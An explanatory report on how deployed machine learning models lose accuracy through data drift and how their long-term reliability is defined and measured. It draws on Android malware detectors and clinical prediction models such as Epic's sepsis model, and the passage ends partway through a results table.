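# Sustainability of machine learning systems: keeping deployed models reliable over their lifetime

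## How a deployed model loses accuracy

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use such models to flag patients who may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and banks use them to stop fraudulent card payments. Developers usually test a model before release, and its users then rely on it for months or years. Its deployment lifetime runs from first real use to withdrawal and includes every update in between. Sustainability here means keeping the model reliable throughout that lifetime at a bearable cost. A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because patients, customers and measuring instruments change.

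### Fitting and testing

Most of these models are supervised, meaning developers fit them to past cases with known outcomes. For a sepsis model, each past case consists of inputs (temperature, heart rate, laboratory results) and a true outcome (whether the patient developed sepsis), also called the label or the ground truth. Fitting, or training, starts with a formula that has many adjustable numbers. A procedure repeatedly runs the inputs through the formula, compares the predictions with the true outcomes and adjusts the numbers to shrink the gap. The finished model takes a new patient's inputs and returns a probability of sepsis. A hospital that wants alerts picks a threshold, say 20%, and the software raises an alert for every patient above it.

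Good performance on the training cases proves little, because a flexible enough formula can reproduce chance features of those particular patients along with any real pattern. Developers therefore fit the model on one part of their historical data, use a second part, the validation set, to choose between versions, and hold back a third, the test set, until the end. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (Studer, Bui et al., 2020), which presents a process model for industrial machine learning projects, describes the test set as a proxy for the environment in which the model will work.

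The test score is a fair estimate of later performance if later cases come from the same distribution as the test cases, with the same mix of people, the same way of measuring them, and the same link between inputs and outcomes. Studer and colleagues name the failure of this assumption as the main reason models deteriorate in use. A test also cannot expose a quirk that the test cases share with the training cases. Studer and colleagues cite image classifiers that scored remarkably well even though they recognised horses by a copyright tag on the horse photographs.

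A model can lose accuracy when it is used in a new place. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, describe a system for diagnosing cataracts that was more than 98% accurate in a pilot study but less than 89% accurate in a trial across several Chinese hospitals. Both figures can be correct because they describe different conditions of use. A model that stays in one hospital can lose accuracy in the same way over time.

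### Ranking cases, and getting the probabilities right

"Accuracy" covers at least two properties, discrimination and calibration, and a model can lose one while keeping the other. Discrimination is the ability to rank cases that have the outcome above cases that do not. Its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 patients assigned a 30% risk will have the event. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated model would leave its AUC unchanged but make it underestimate risk by half.

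*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of 2 million British patients that compared two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776, so they ranked patients about equally well, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the customary 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, against 110 for QRISK2. Anyone choosing by AUC alone would have picked NICE Framingham and nearly doubled the number of men selected for treatment.

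### What can change

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation between those data and the true outcome. Degradation is a fall in the model's performance since launch. The terms for drift are inconsistent. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, while other papers call all such changes "dataset shift" and use "concept drift" for only one type. The narrower usage is more helpful because different types of change need different repairs.

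The simplest change affects only the inputs. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of shopping habits that vary with the seasons while fraudsters' methods stay the same. People buy different things in December than in June, but any given purchase is just as likely to be fraudulent. If $X$ is the inputs and $Y$ the outcome, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y|X)$ does not. A perfect model would stay accurate, but real models can still underperform after such a change, as *Shift Happens* (2021) points out. This can happen, for example, when new cases fall where training data were sparse and the model fit poorly.

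The outcome can also become more or less frequent, as when fraud grows from a tiny share of all payments to a larger one. Fraudulent and honest payments each look the same as before, so $P(X|Y)$ stays the same while $P(Y)$ changes. This change can still make the model less accurate.

### The same test at two frequencies

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it gives an alert for 90 of every 100 people who have a condition, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it gives no alert for 90 of every 100 people who do not. If 10% of 1,000 people have the condition, the test gives correct alerts for 90 of those 100 people and false alerts for 90 of the other 900, so 50% of the 180 alerts are correct.

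Now let the frequency fall to 2%. Twenty people have the condition and 18 of them get an alert; 980 do not have it and 98 of them get an alert anyway. That makes 18 right out of 116, or about 16%. In general, with frequency $p$, sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, the share of alerts that are right is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}.$$

The model has not changed, and it still classifies 900 of every 1,000 people correctly. A dashboard of overall accuracy would therefore show no change, even though only one in six of the alerts that staff answer is now correct, down from one in two.

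The model's calibration has failed. If it attached a probability of 50% to each alert, that number was correct at the old frequency of 10% but is about three times too high at the new frequency of 2%. *Shift Happens* describes the standard correction, which uses Bayes' theorem to replace the old frequency with the new one. An alert from this test multiplies the odds of having the condition by 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1). At a frequency of 10%, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and an alert makes them even. At 2%, the starting odds are 1 to 49, and an alert raises them to 9 to 49, a probability of about 16%. This correction works without refitting the model, provided that the new frequency is known.

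*How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* (Leung, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses readings from a wearable glucose sensor to predict dangerously low blood sugar within the next hour. The model had an AUC of 0.946, a sensitivity of 0.896 and a specificity of 0.845. In the data, 4.68% of cases were positive, which implies that about 22% of the model's alerts were correct. If 10% of cases were positive and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 39% of its alerts would be correct.

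Sensitivity and specificity often change when the frequency changes, although that last step assumes they stay constant. When Leung and colleagues selected periods in which users' blood sugar was generally low, low-sugar events were more frequent and specificity was lower, because the model seemed to over-predict these events when readings were low but steady.

### Concept drift

Concept drift, in the narrow sense, is a change in the relation between inputs and true outcomes, so the same input now calls for a different prediction. A change in how common positive cases are also alters the right probability for a given input, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so arithmetic alone can correct the predictions. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the example of a new threshold for what counts as positive. If doctors lower the blood pressure at which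 they diagnose hypertension, a patient with an unchanged reading can move from healthy to ill.

In the best-known medical case, the University of Michigan's hospital had to switch off a sepsis-alert model in April 2020. The model came from Epic Systems, a large vendor of hospital records software. According to Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, it was raising spurious alerts because COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports a jump in alerts across four health systems, even though cancelled operations had left the hospitals with fewer patients. Finlayson and colleagues also mention a changed patient population, so concept drift and a sicker mix of patients probably both contributed,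 but alert counts alone cannot separate the two.

If the kinds of fever that signal a disease have changed since a model was trained, correcting for how common the disease is will not fix the model. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* concludes that the model needs further training, possibly with newly labelled cases.

### Faults upstream

A model can lose accuracy when the way data is recorded changes, even if the conditions being measured stay the same. Studer and colleagues give the example of a software update that changes the units of a signal, after which the model keeps running but uses wrongly scaled values. A larger change in recording occurred when American hospitals switched from the ICD-9 international diagnosis codes to ICD-10. Finlayson and colleagues note that in insurance claims from more than 18 million adults, the apparent frequency of one in six diagnostic categories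 immediately shifted by more than 20%. They also describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care whose performance dropped suddenly when the hospital changed its data management software, because the new software recorded identical measurements in a subtly different way. Modifying the data input allowed the model to work with both systems.

Sensors also vary. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found differences in set-up among 498 British breast-screening machines, and in their software versions over time. The audit did not measure how these differences affect AI software. But *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system went into a live trial at 12 sites, the incoming data differed enough that the system's alert threshold had to be reset.

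It is hard to predict which upstream changes will harm a model. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) analyses the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Two of the hospitals had upgraded their test for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. The upgrade produced no detectable shift, although such upgrades are often cited as a risk to models fitted to the older tests, because the newer ones come back positive in many more situations. At another hospital, a change in how many BNP and D-dimer tests (markers for heart failure and blood clots) the staff ordered did produce a shift, and the model's predictions of death became worse for several groups of patients. A possible explanation is that ordering a test is itself informative. Finlayson and colleagues cite a finding that, for up to 86% of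 laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result.

*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that the kinds of shift occur together more often than not, since one change, such as a new rule about which patients to admit, can cause all of them. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease built on patients of whom 31% had the disease and then tested in Innsbruck, where 44% had it. The higher frequency alone should have made the model's estimates too low, but they were too high, so either something else also differed or the model was inaccurate from the start.

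### Drift without degradation

Drift does not always make a model less accurate. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tracked a chest X-ray model across 239,235 images from an Ontario hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A statistical comparison of the images and the model's outputs detected the first wave after some delay, but the model's AUC hardly changed. In the glucose study, periods of highly variable blood sugar were among the furthest from the training data, yet the model caught a larger share of low-sugar events in them than it did overall, apparently because sudden drops are easier to predict.

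*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor can raise an alarm even when a model's outputs stay practically the same. An image classifier turns a picture into a long list of internal numbers, then computes its answer from them. The researchers changed these numbers only in directions that the final computation ignores, so every output stayed the same to about thirteen decimal places. A monitor on the internal numbers still raised the alarm in all six trials.

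Still, whether a shift in the inputs is harmless depends on what is measured. The AUC of the X-ray model was an average over 14 conditions. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of patients from one hospital site, the averaged scores moved by less than 3%, but scores for single conditions were more sensitive. AUC also does not measure calibration. Predictions can also get worse while the inputs look unchanged, as in the moved-threshold example, where a growing share of the predictions is wrong. Only true outcomes can reveal this kind of failure, so monitoring the inputs will not detect it.

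### Waiting for the true outcome

How soon a prediction can be checked depends on the task. The glucose model predicts one hour ahead, so its users can check each prediction an hour later. A prediction of ten-year cardiovascular risk takes ten years to check in full. Researchers tested Google's mammography system retrospectively on 115,973 mammograms with 39 months of follow-up, because a cancer that a reader misses may be found only much later. The machines and the patients may change again during such a long wait.

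Records of outcomes can also be incomplete. The Toronto records contain deaths in hospital but not deaths after discharge. Where the true outcome is an expert's judgement, as with X-rays, each label takes a specialist's time, so hospitals may label only a sample. That sample becomes misleading if the patients change but the hospital keeps sampling in the same way. Some outcomes are never observed. For example, a bank that refuses a loan will not learn whether the applicant would have repaid it.

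Software that labels data automatically, for instance by reading doctors' notes, removes the delay and most of the expense. But Kore and colleagues warn that the same drift that affects the deployed model can also affect the labelling software. They point to evidence that doctors write more negatively about obese patients. If the share of such patients rises, a language model that extracts diagnoses from the notes may become less accurate, and its labels would then no longer be a reliable check on the deployed model.

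## What it means for a machine learning system to be sustainable

Researchers disagree about whether a model that needs maintenance can be called sustainable. In malware detection, a sustainable detector is one that keeps working without retraining. In medicine, a sustainable tool is one that people keep reliable by maintaining it. A sepsis model that a hospital corrects every month could therefore meet the medical definition but not the one used in malware detection.

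### Lasting without retraining

Android malware detectors quickly lose accuracy because malware authors keep changing their programs and Android itself changes. In *A Preliminary Study On the Sustainability of Android Malware Detection*, Cai (2018) argued that a practical detector must therefore stay accurate without frequent retraining. Retraining is expensive, and a developer cannot retrain on malware that nobody has identified yet.

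*Assessing and Improving Malware Detection Sustainability through App Evolution Studies* (Cai, 2019) divides sustainability into reusability and stability. Reusability is a malware detector's average accuracy when its training and test apps come from the same year, which estimates how well it would do after retraining on current data. Stability is its average accuracy when it is trained on apps from year $x$ and tested on apps from year $x+n$ without being updated. A stability figure means little without its $n$, since a detector may still be accurate after one year but not after three.

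A detector can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Mudflow, which learns only from benign apps, had the lowest reusability of the six detectors Cai compared, 62%, but the second-highest stability, 50%. DroidSieve had a reusability of 83% and a stability of 35%. Of these two, DroidSieve is the better choice for a company that can retrain every year, and Mudflow is better for one that cannot.

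### Lasting through maintenance

*Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) assumes that hospitals will change and that no model will withstand every change. It describes four approaches to maintenance and recommends that hospitals use them together.

Preventive work happens mostly at the design stage. Developers choose inputs and training methods that should depend less on temporary circumstances, or they build a model that keeps learning from new patients. The second option has no stability in Cai's sense, because the model is constantly being updated. Davis and colleagues note that methods for building stable models are still in development, and that someone must monitor a continuously learning model in case it learns the wrong thing.

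Preemptive work deals with changes that a hospital can anticipate. A team of clinicians and technical staff follows planned software updates and new treatment guidelines, works out which models each will affect, and adapts those models beforehand. For example, hospitals knew in advance about the American switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes and could remap a model's inputs. Preemptive work requires continuous attention from experts, and some corrections have to wait until there is enough data from the new conditions.

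Responsive work relies on software that tracks a model's inputs and performance and triggers an update when something goes wrong. This software can catch gradual, unannounced changes, such as a disease becoming more common. But it can also trigger updates for statistically significant changes that make no difference to patients.

Reactive work begins when a doctor complains. Hospitals have long relied on it by default, but Davis and colleagues want it to be the last resort, because by then patients may have been at risk and the doctor may have stopped trusting the tool. However, doctors can report problems that the monitoring software's accuracy scores would not reveal, such as an accurate prediction that now arrives too late in the working day to be useful.

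The framework's claim that the four approaches work better together rests on argument rather than experiment. It is plausible because each approach misses problems that another can catch. Cai's two measures also fit into the framework, since preventive design aims for stability and a responsive system that retrains a model needs that model to be reusable.

### Environmental sustainability, robustness and maintainability

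Environmental sustainability concerns the energy, water and materials a system consumes. It can conflict with reliability because every retraining run uses electricity. A model with a small environmental footprint may still be badly out of date.

Robustness is the ability to keep working on unusual, damaged or deliberately altered inputs, whenever they arrive. Cai tested the six detectors on benchmark malware whose code had been deliberately disguised, for example by encrypting text and renaming parts. DroidSieve handled the disguises well, with accuracy less than 2% lower than on ordinary malware of the same period, yet it had the lowest stability over time of the six. Cai treated attacks aimed at a particular detector as a separate problem, but admitted that they would also shorten DroidSpan's useful life. A malicious app could add pointless operations until its behaviour resembled a benign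 app's.

Maintainability is how easily people can change a system. It helps a model last only if somebody does the maintenance. A well-documented model that can be retrained in an afternoon will still degrade if nobody retrains it.

### DroidSpan and MamaDroid

Cai's own detector, DroidSpan, runs an app on a simulated phone, feeds it random inputs and records what it does. It then computes 52 percentages from this record, such as the share of the app's operations that read account details or send messages. MamaDroid, the leading detector for long-term use at the time, analyses an app's code without running it and models the sequence of requests that the app could make to the Android system.

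In the 2018 study, Cai trained both on malware from 2010 to 2012 and tested them on malware from each year between 2013 and 2017. He scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are correct) with recall (the share of malware that the detector finds, also called sensitivity):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

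After one year, DroidSpan scored 98% and MamaDroid 93%. After four years, DroidSpan scored 93% and MamaDroid 70%, and after five years, DroidSpan scored 83% and MamaDroid 34%.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Each test year had only 101 to 335 malicious apps, and for 2013 to 2016 Cai used only malware that at least 32 of 63 antivirus programs had flagged. Such malware may have been easier to recognise. The results table also lists the same benign apps for training and testing, although Cai writes in the text that the sets did not overlap. If the table is right, the detectors had already seen the benign test apps, and the tests would understate how often they raise false alarms in use.

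Cai's 2019 study was larger and better designed. It used 26,382 apps from 2010 to 2017, took the benign and malicious apps in each test from the same year, and ran all 28 combinations of an earlier training year and a later test year. DroidSpan's average fell to 72% and MamaDroid's to 42%, but these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier study's because they average F1 over benign and malicious apps, while the earlier ones cover malware only. On the later measure, random guessing would score about 50% on Cai's collection, since close to half its apps were malicious. MamaDroid therefore did worse than chance on average, even though it scored 88% when its training and test apps came from the same year.

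When trained on apps from 2010, most of the detectors did best on apps from 2014, so performance did not fall steadily. One year's result therefore does not prove that a detector is no longer useful or that it has recovered.

DroidSpan's advantage probably comes from its inputs. On average, each of its percentages was either higher for malware than for benign apps in every year or lower in every year. Cai examined the 100 most important inputs for each of the other five detectors and found none with this consistency. For example, a count of how often an app receives network data was higher for malware in some years and higher for benign apps in others, so a rule learned in one year could be backwards in the next. But Cai had picked DroidSpan's inputs for their consistency across several years of apps. Although those apps were separate from the test apps, a developer working in 2010 could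 not have examined apps from later years.

### Why training data must predate test data

Developers often test a malware detector by cross-validation. They shuffle all their apps, divide them into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat until each part has served as the test. This is reasonable when the order of the cases does not matter, but it lets a malware detector train on apps from 2016 and then be tested on apps from 2014. Malware comes in families of related programs that share code, so even one later member of a family in the training data can help the detector recognize many of the others. A deployed detector has no later members to learn from when a new family appears.

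*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much worse Android malware detectors perform on apps newer than their training data. It used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Drebin's F1 score fell from 0.91 under cross-validation to 0.58 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. MamaDroid's fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

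Pendlebury and colleagues require every training app to be older than every test app, and the benign and malicious apps in a test to come from the same period. Without the second rule, a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones, for instance by checking for Android functions that did not exist when the malware was written. Cai's 2018 study broke this rule by pairing malware from 2016 with benign apps from either 2014 and earlier or 2017.

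They also require a realistic share of malware in the test, about 10% for Android by their estimate. With 90% malware in both training and testing, MamaDroid scored 0.96 even with the dates in the right order. Precision depends on how common the positive cases are, as with the medical test whose alerts became less reliable when a condition grew rarer. Cai's 2019 study put the dates in the right order but kept a roughly even split, so it does not show how many alerts would be correct where only one app in ten is malicious.

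### Area Under Time

To compare detectors that decay at different rates, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed a single score, Area Under Time (AUT). A researcher divides the test period into $N$ equal slots, such as months, and computes a measure $f$, such as F1, separately for each slot. If $f_k$ is the score in slot $k$, then

$$\mathrm{AUT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{f_1+f_2}{2}+\frac{f_2+f_3}{2}+\dots+\frac{f_{N-1}+f_N}{2}\right).$$

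Each term is the average of two neighbouring scores, and dividing by $N-1$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. A detector with a perfect score in every slot has an AUT of 1. Over 24 months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.58, MamaDroid 0.32 and a deep-learning detector 0.64. But Drebin scored higher than the deep-learning detector for the first few months, so a company that planned to retrain every quarter might have done better with Drebin.

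AUT is an average, and an average says nothing about direction. Take a detector with F1 scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.72, 0.60 and 0.50 in five successive slots. Its AUT is

$$\frac{0.90+0.785+0.66+0.55}{4}\approx 0.724.$$

A detector that scores 0.72 in every slot has an AUT of 0.72, very slightly below the first detector's. But somebody choosing a detector for the following year would want the steady one, because the first detector ends at 0.50 and is still falling.

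Other measures supply the missing information. The extended version of the work, *TESSERACT* (2024), also computes AUT over shorter windows, such as three or six months, to show which detector is ahead at each stage. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) uses the Theil–Sen slope, which is the median of the slopes between all pairs of monthly scores. This slope is about −0.12 per slot for the falling detector above and zero for the steady one. A slope cannot replace AUT, though, because a detector stuck at 0.30 also has a slope of zero. A buyer needs to know a detector's overall level of performance, its trend and its most recent score.

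### Malware detectors on data up to 2025

Datasets covering longer periods have since confirmed that the problem persists. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assembled just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. They trained four standard kinds of model on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year as a baseline test. LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, did best on that test, with an F1 of 97.5%. Its average F1 fell to 59.5% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and to 47.2% on apps from 2018 to 2025.

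The baseline score is slightly too high because the model had already seen apps from 2014 when it was tested on apps from the end of 2013. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of benign and malicious apps but could not find enough malware for some years, including 2023 to 2025. This lowers the later F1 scores, because F1 falls when malware is rarer even if the detector is unchanged. The share of malware that the detector misses is not affected by this, and it rose from 1.7% to 51% and then 64%. Over the same periods, the share of benign apps that it wrongly flagged fell from 2.7% to 1.3%, so the old detector flagged fewer apps overall because it no longer recognised most malware.

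The decline was uneven. The F1 averages for the later periods have standard deviations of 27 to 28 percentage points across years and repeated runs. The decline was also milder in an older collection, API Graph, where the F1 of the same kind of model, trained on apps from 2012, fell from 86% on 2013 apps to 68% on apps from 2015 to 2018. Android detectors therefore have no single rate of decay.

Newer designs have not removed the problem. In *Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 published detectors and tested them on 221,310 apps from 2011 to 2020 and 7,911 from 2021 to 2024. They found that the detectors remain vulnerable to changes in malware and that a more powerful model does not guarantee better detection. *McNdroid* (2026), which covers 12 years of Android malware, reports that long-term change is also difficult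 for methods that adapt a detector to new data.

Design choices can make a model somewhat more sustainable. *TIF* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides training apps by date and encourages the model to rely on signs of malice that hold in every period. Its example is Airpush, an adware family. Airpush's developers rewrote it to get around restrictions in Android 8.0, but the later version still fetched advertisements from a web address and ran in the background to display them. On ten years of data, the method slowed degradation, with the clearest benefit soon after deployment. This usefully lengthens the time between updates, though the detector still needs them.

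### A working definition

Neither sense of the word is enough by itself. Requiring a model to last without retraining would exclude useful systems whose owners can update them easily. Calling every maintained model sustainable would include those whose maintenance is failing or about to become unaffordable. A better definition combines three conditions. A machine learning system is sustainable over a stated period if:

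- its performance stays above a stated level;
- the evidence for that performance stays current;
- its operator can bear the upkeep.

The level has to be defined by a specific measure and the people or cases it applies to. "Accurate" is too vague, because a model can keep ranking patients correctly while its probabilities become inaccurate. A malware detector, for example, might be required to find at least 80% of malware each month while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of benign apps.

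Evidence that a model is reliable is current if it describes the present version of the model under present conditions. A test at launch shows only that the model met the required level of reliability at that time. How often an operator must renew the evidence depends on how fast conditions change and how soon the true outcomes are known.

Upkeep includes computing, labelling and the time of the people who monitor the system. Cai estimated that retraining MamaDroid on 10,000 apps would take five and a half days. DroidSpan's learning step would take less than two minutes for the same number, but running and analysing each app takes almost six minutes, so preparing 10,000 new apps one after another would take about 40 days. Splitting that work across several machines would be faster but cost more. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022)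 adds the cost of labelling enough new apps. The same model may therefore be sustainable for a large company but not for a small one.

### Hard cases

A model that stays accurate only because its developers refit it every week has poor stability, so Cai's original definition would exclude it. It can still meet all three conditions if the weekly work is affordable and each new version is properly checked. The checking may be harder than the refitting. Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that antivirus verdicts on an app settle only after about a year, so a detector refitted weekly on the newest apps would be trained and tested on labels that may still change. If the supply of labels stopped for two months, this detector might also fall below its required level while a more stable one stayed above it.

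Suppose a sepsis model finds 90% of cases in most patients but only 40% in one small group. If 50 of every 1,000 patients with sepsis belong to that group, the model finds 855 cases among the others and 20 within the group, or 87.5% overall. The model would meet the performance condition if the hospital required 85% for all patients together. But if doctors use the model for everyone, the required level should apply to each group that they have reason to distinguish, and this model fails. It fails even if the 40% has never changed, in which case the model has not degraded but was inadequate for those patients from the start. Checking small groups also takes longer, because only one in every 20 sepsis cases here occurs in the group.

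A model that remains accurate although nobody checks it fails the evidence condition, because its operator has no way of knowing that it is still accurate and would keep using it if it were not. The LightGBM detector, for example, raised fewer false alarms as it missed more malware, so a company that relied on complaints might have concluded that it was improving. The unchecked model is the most debatable case, since its predictions are as good as those of an identical model under close supervision. It seems odd to call only one of them sustainable, and a definition based only on performance would include both. The owner of the unchecked model could meet the evidence condition without changing the model, by regularly testing it on recent cases with known outcomes.

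## How fast deployed models have degraded

Researchers measure degradation in two ways. Some fit a model to records from before a certain date and test it on later records, as if they had launched it on that date. Others track a model that people are using. The first method is cheaper and more common. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) note in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* that most medical studies of degradation have used research datasets or registries, and few have used predictions from live systems.

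### Simulated launches on 32 datasets

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, simulated model deployments on 32 datasets. The datasets covered flight delays at American airports (15), share prices (11), waiting times at outpatient clinics (4) and the weather in Basel (2). The researchers paired each dataset with four common kinds of model, from a linear formula to a neural network, making 128 combinations.

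For each combination they picked a launch date at random, fitted the model to the year of data before it, and tested the model on data from a randomly chosen number of days later. They repeated this 20,000 times. Their measure of error was the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared gaps between prediction and true outcome. If $t_0$ is the launch date and $dT$ is the model's age, the relative error is

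$$E_{rel}(dT)=\frac{MSE(t_0+dT)}{MSE(t_0)}.$$

A value of 1 means the model is as accurate as it was at launch. A value of 2 means its MSE has doubled, which makes its typical error about 41% larger, since 1.41 squared is about 2.

Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations. They do not state how much the relative error had to rise, or for how long, before a combination counted as degraded. Relative error also does not show how good the model was initially. All the models started with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for) between 0.7 and 0.9. If the outcome varies as much as before, doubling the MSE lowers an $R^2$ of 0.9 to 0.8, which many users could accept, but lowers an $R^2$ of 0.7 to 0.4.

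### Why 91% is not a failure rate

The 91% refers to the combinations of model and dataset tested in the experiment, which are a poor sample of deployed models. Of the 32 datasets, 26 cover airports or stocks, and a bad winter or a market crash affects many of them at once. Each dataset was also used for four models, so the 128 results are far from independent. All the models predict quantities such as a delay or a price, whereas a sepsis model or a malware detector sorts cases into classes. The models were also not retrained as they aged, as they might be in real use.

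The figure could also be too low because Vela and colleagues left out datasets in which the outcome changed abruptly, and operators can't avoid such changes in practice. The researchers excluded these datasets because they wanted to know whether models degrade when nothing looks wrong.

The paper's larger claim is that ageing is separate from drift and is caused by the models themselves. In partial support, a neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear model stayed accurate on the same data. But a fixed model always gives the same answer to the same input, so its error can rise only if the cases change. Choosing launch dates at random averages over those changes but doesn't remove them. A safer reading is that the same drift can severely degrade one model while barely affecting another.

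### Kidney injury and heart surgery

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) fitted seven models to data from patients admitted to American Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003. The models predicted which patients would suddenly lose kidney function during their stay. They then tested the models on admissions from the next nine years.

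All seven models kept ranking patients about as well as before, with an AUC of roughly 0.75, but they overestimated risk. The overestimate grew over the years for the regression models, which add up weighted inputs, but stayed small and steady for the random forest (an average of many decision trees) and the neural network. The models overestimated risk mainly because kidney injury became less common. It fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023). After that fall, a model that still predicted 7.7% on average would overestimate risk by about a quarter.

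Van Calster and colleagues describe a check of EuroSCORE, a formula for the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, against 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Predicted deaths had risen from about 1.4 times actual deaths to 2.7 times. Surgeons were probably taking on riskier patients because care had improved, so predicted deaths rose while actual deaths fell. EuroSCORE's AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend, so a hospital that tracked only AUC would have missed the problem.

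Android malware detectors lost far more of their accuracy in less time than the kidney models did, perhaps because malware authors try to evade them.

No modeling method has proved more durable than the others in every setting. Davis (2017), in the thesis *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, found that random forests and neural networks degraded less than most regression methods at predicting death within 30 days of admission, although one regression method, which penalizes large weights, did about as well as the random forest. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, describes a study of hospital readmissions with the opposite result. Logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1, the ideal value, in later periods, while the tree-based models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93, meaning that their high predictions were too high and their low ones too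 low.

### Sepsis alerts before and during COVID-19

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from Epic's sepsis model, which the University of Michigan switched off in April 2020. It compared the week beginning three weeks before the first COVID-19 case with the week beginning three weeks after it. The number of patients fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Two weeks later the hospitals were getting 1,504 alerts a day.

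Cancelled operations explain some of this, because they kept many healthier people out of hospital. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts spread over 6,634 patients would give a rate of only 14%. The remaining patients must therefore also have triggered alerts more often. Wong and colleagues did not check whether the alerts were correct, so the 43% measures the extra load on staff rather than any loss of accuracy.

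### Sepsis models since then

Outside tests of the same model had mixed results. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 review, the model had an AUC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and still raised alerts on 18% of hospitalisations. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across several evaluations. None of these figures establishes that the model got worse, because a model can perform badly in a hospital from its first day.

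Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. The new version had AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one from 0.65 to 0.84. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

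The old version dated from 2018, and its age may explain part of that gap. But the new version also uses a different method and local data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of age. The comparison also gives only one result per health system for the whole period, so it cannot show a trend.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports changes over time. The study followed four systems, one of them for sepsis, in everyday use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time.

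| System | AUC: before launch | AUC: first 6 months | AUC: later | Slope: before launch | Slope: first 6 months | Slope: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
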